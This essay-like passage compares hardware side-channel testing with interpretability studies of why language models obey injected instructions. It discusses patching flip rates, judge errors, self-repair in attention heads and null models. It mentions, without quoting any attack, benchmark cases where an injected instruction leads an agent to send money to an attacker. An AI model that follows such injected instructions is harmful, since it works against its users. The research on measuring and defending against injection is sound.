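In a benchmark, researchers know whether injected text is present because they put it there, but it is less clear whether the model followed it. A program can check whether a simulated agent sent money to the attacker's account, but a chatbot may refuse and then partly comply, or repeat the instruction while summarising a document. Researchers have to decide how to count such answers, and Wen and colleagues used keywords and a second language model.

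Random errors by the judge make effects look smaller. Suppose one donor causes refusal in 90% of runs and a control donor in 30%, and the judge mislabels a tenth of the answers in each group. The measured rates are then 82% and 34%, so the difference shrinks from 60 percentage points to 48. Errors that depend on the donor are more dangerous because they can create a false effect. For example, if the judge counts garbled text as a refusal, a donor that only garbles the model's output will appear to cause refusal.

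What counts as an injection also depends on what the user wants, whereas an S-box output does not depend on anyone's intentions. If the user tells the agent to carry out every task listed in a document, a sentence that would otherwise be an injection may become part of the job.

### No leakage model for instructions

Chip evaluators can start from physics, because switching a transistor uses energy. *A Methodology to Achieve Provable Side-Channel Security in Real-World Implementations* (Belaïd, Cassiers and colleagues, 2025) reviews the formal models that cryptographers have built on this basis. In the probing model, an attacker learns the exact values of a limited number of internal variables. In the random probing model, each wire reveals its value with some probability p, independently of the others. If p is 1% and the chip splits a secret into three shares, the chance that all three leak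 in a single use is 0.01³, or one in a million. The noisy leakage model, which is closer to a real device, assumes that every operation reveals a noisy function of the values it handles.

Proofs in the noisy model assume that an operation's leakage depends only on its own inputs and that the noise in different operations is independent. Real chips often violate these assumptions. The first fails when a new value overwrites an old one, as in the bus register where two masks cancelled. Belaïd and colleagues developed a direct test of the first assumption and tried it on a microcontroller, but they say that passing it is not a formal proof. Physics therefore gives the evaluator a good starting model, but the model may not fit the device.

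Interpretability researchers have no comparably established starting model. No known law determines how a decision to follow an injected instruction must appear in a residual stream. Researchers who use linear probes or patch along a few directions assume that the decision corresponds to directions in activation space. Success on a set of prompts supports that assumption for those prompts, but failure could mean that the information is absent or takes another form. A null result from correlation analysis on a chip is ambiguous in the same way, though the evaluator knows more about which alternative models to try.

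### Exact readings and uncertain choices

A chip evaluator averages thousands of traces to separate a weak signal from measurement noise. Researchers can read a model's activations essentially without noise, so reading the same run again adds almost no information. Their uncertainty comes mainly from their choice of prompts, donors and measures.

Choosing prompts has no good counterpart in chip testing. An evaluator can draw AES plaintexts uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so "a random input" has an exact meaning, but there is no agreed distribution of emails, web pages and attacks. A larger sample of customer-service attacks would have given a more precise flip rate for that kind of attack, but it would not have predicted the fall from 91.7% to 12.2% on the varied public attacks.

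Some randomness returns when the model samples its words. Wen and colleagues repeated their patching at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The flip rate stayed close to 90% at layer 24, but at layer 1 it rose from 2.3% at the lowest temperature to 20.0% at the highest, probably because a rerun can end in refusal by chance. A researcher who had not measured how often unpatched reruns change their outcome could therefore mistake a 20% flip rate at an early layer for an effect of the patch.

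Researchers can also standardise the wrong choice. In Mahale's study, how a removed connection was replaced and how the prompts were corrupted jointly accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the performance measure accounted for only 0.7%. Yet agreeing on the performance measure did the most to reduce disagreement about the final statement. The measure also affected whether an analysis produced a circuit at all. With one measure almost every analysis produced one, but with another 78% failed to. Mahale concludes that a standards body guided by circuit structure would standardise the replacement method and leave nearly all the disagreement in place.

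### Self-repair

When a researcher removes part of a transformer, later parts can compensate within the same run, without retraining, so the removed part looks less important than it was. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the result.

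In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models of several sizes and families partly compensated for the removal of single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. Removing a head usually still did some damage, but a small amount of damage doesn't show that the head is unimportant, and even a large amount may understate its importance.

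The best-studied example is the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's preference for the right name as that name's logit minus the wrong name's. Removing all three heads reduced this preference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57.

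*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair in this circuit to two other heads, which normally lower the model's score for the name it is about to give. When the copying heads are removed, these two lower it less.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in measurements from the intact model, even if these include the effect of removing either one alone. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the three copying heads, and rank the heads by the increase. This ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

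They also checked whether removing any similar set of heads would have exposed the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the copying heads in depth, loss of task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The subtraction test on the AES coprocessor had no such control. The evidence is weaker outside the name task. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on several mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

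Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything wakes up. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. For most of the later directions they tested, the contribution E to the right answer followed a straight line:

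E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when λ is zero, and γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the signal. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the part contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed and 2 when the signal is reversed. It looks idle until the researcher intervenes, but it follows the same rule throughout. Gong's account of dormant backups and Ahmad's account of fixed counterweights can therefore describe the same behaviour.

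Of the 68 directions with a reliable link, 52 were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of a direction's range. They acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit these intermediate points. They also found that γ tended to be larger where the network's weights coupled a direction more closely to the original neurons. This relationship is perhaps the nearest thing in these studies to a leakage model, because the researchers could use the weights to predict the relative strength of the responses. But it covers one task at one position in the text, and it predicts the ranking of the strengths, not their exact values or signs.

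Their formula also shows why "removing" a neuron can be misleading. If its activation is a for a statement and a′ for the opposite version, setting it to v gives:

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false version. Setting it to 4 in both cases would remove the distinction. Setting it to 0, a common form of ablation, gives λ = −4 for the true statement, which is a greatly exaggerated signal that the statement is false. For the false statement, it gives λ = 4, which reinforces the right answer. A study that averages over both kinds of statement would therefore combine harmful and helpful effects.

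None of these experiments involved injected instructions, but the problem applies whenever researchers disable parts of a model to find which ones make it obey such instructions. If the model still obeys the attacker with one head switched off, that head may be irrelevant, or later heads may have compensated for its loss. A leakage test avoids the problem because it disables nothing on the chip. Fault tests have the same problem, but the chip's designers built the backups and can list them.

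### The case that the discipline transfers

The same rules for fair comparison apply whether the data come from a chip or a transformer. In two transformer studies, a kind of control familiar from chip testing changed the conclusion. Kale and Vishwanath exposed the false alarms of standard probes without a theory of instructions, and Wen and colleagues needed only a random donor to show that some high flip rates meant little.

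Chip testing also developed without a complete physical model. Evaluators can run TVLA without knowing which gate leaks or why, and they still use masking proofs while addressing the assumptions that real devices violate. This suggests that interpretability researchers can report error rates and set thresholds in advance without waiting for a theory of how models represent instructions.

Neural networks are in some ways easier to test than chips. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers have full access to the system, can intervene anywhere and can build their own null models. They can randomise a network's weights and test it again, whereas a chip laboratory cannot scramble a device's wiring in the same way. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Some other nulls, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at one layer,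 take little more compute than running the model once.

### The case that the question is too vague

The leakage test works because its null hypothesis, that a device's power draw does not depend on its secrets, is also the security requirement. An equivalent null hypothesis cannot be the security requirement for a language model. A model that reads an email has to represent its contents, including any injected instruction, so its activations must differ from those for a clean email. Every working model would therefore fail a non-specific test. The researcher has to say which differences are harmful, which requires the missing specification.

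*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems: estimates vary between samples, no available explanation fits well, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, or the researcher measures something other than what the claim is about. Ordinary statistics deals with variation between samples, and good nulls catch many mismatches between measurement and claim. But more precise estimates don't help when several explanations fit equally well. In the network that copies its input into A and B, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B would both still score perfectly after a million more examples.

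The games processor example supports this view. The simulated results were exact, so a stricter significance level would not have prevented anyone from naming a "Donkey Kong transistor". The label "the layer where the model decides to obey" could be misleading in the same way.

This objection is strong against claims about what a component is for, but much weaker against claims about what an intervention does. Once the judge is fixed, researchers can test whether a particular donor increases refusals on a defined set of prompts by more than a random donor does, and the chip evaluators' statistical practices would help. To infer a mechanism from that result, researchers need interventions for which the competing explanations predict different outcomes, and in a large model they seldom know in advance which interventions those are.
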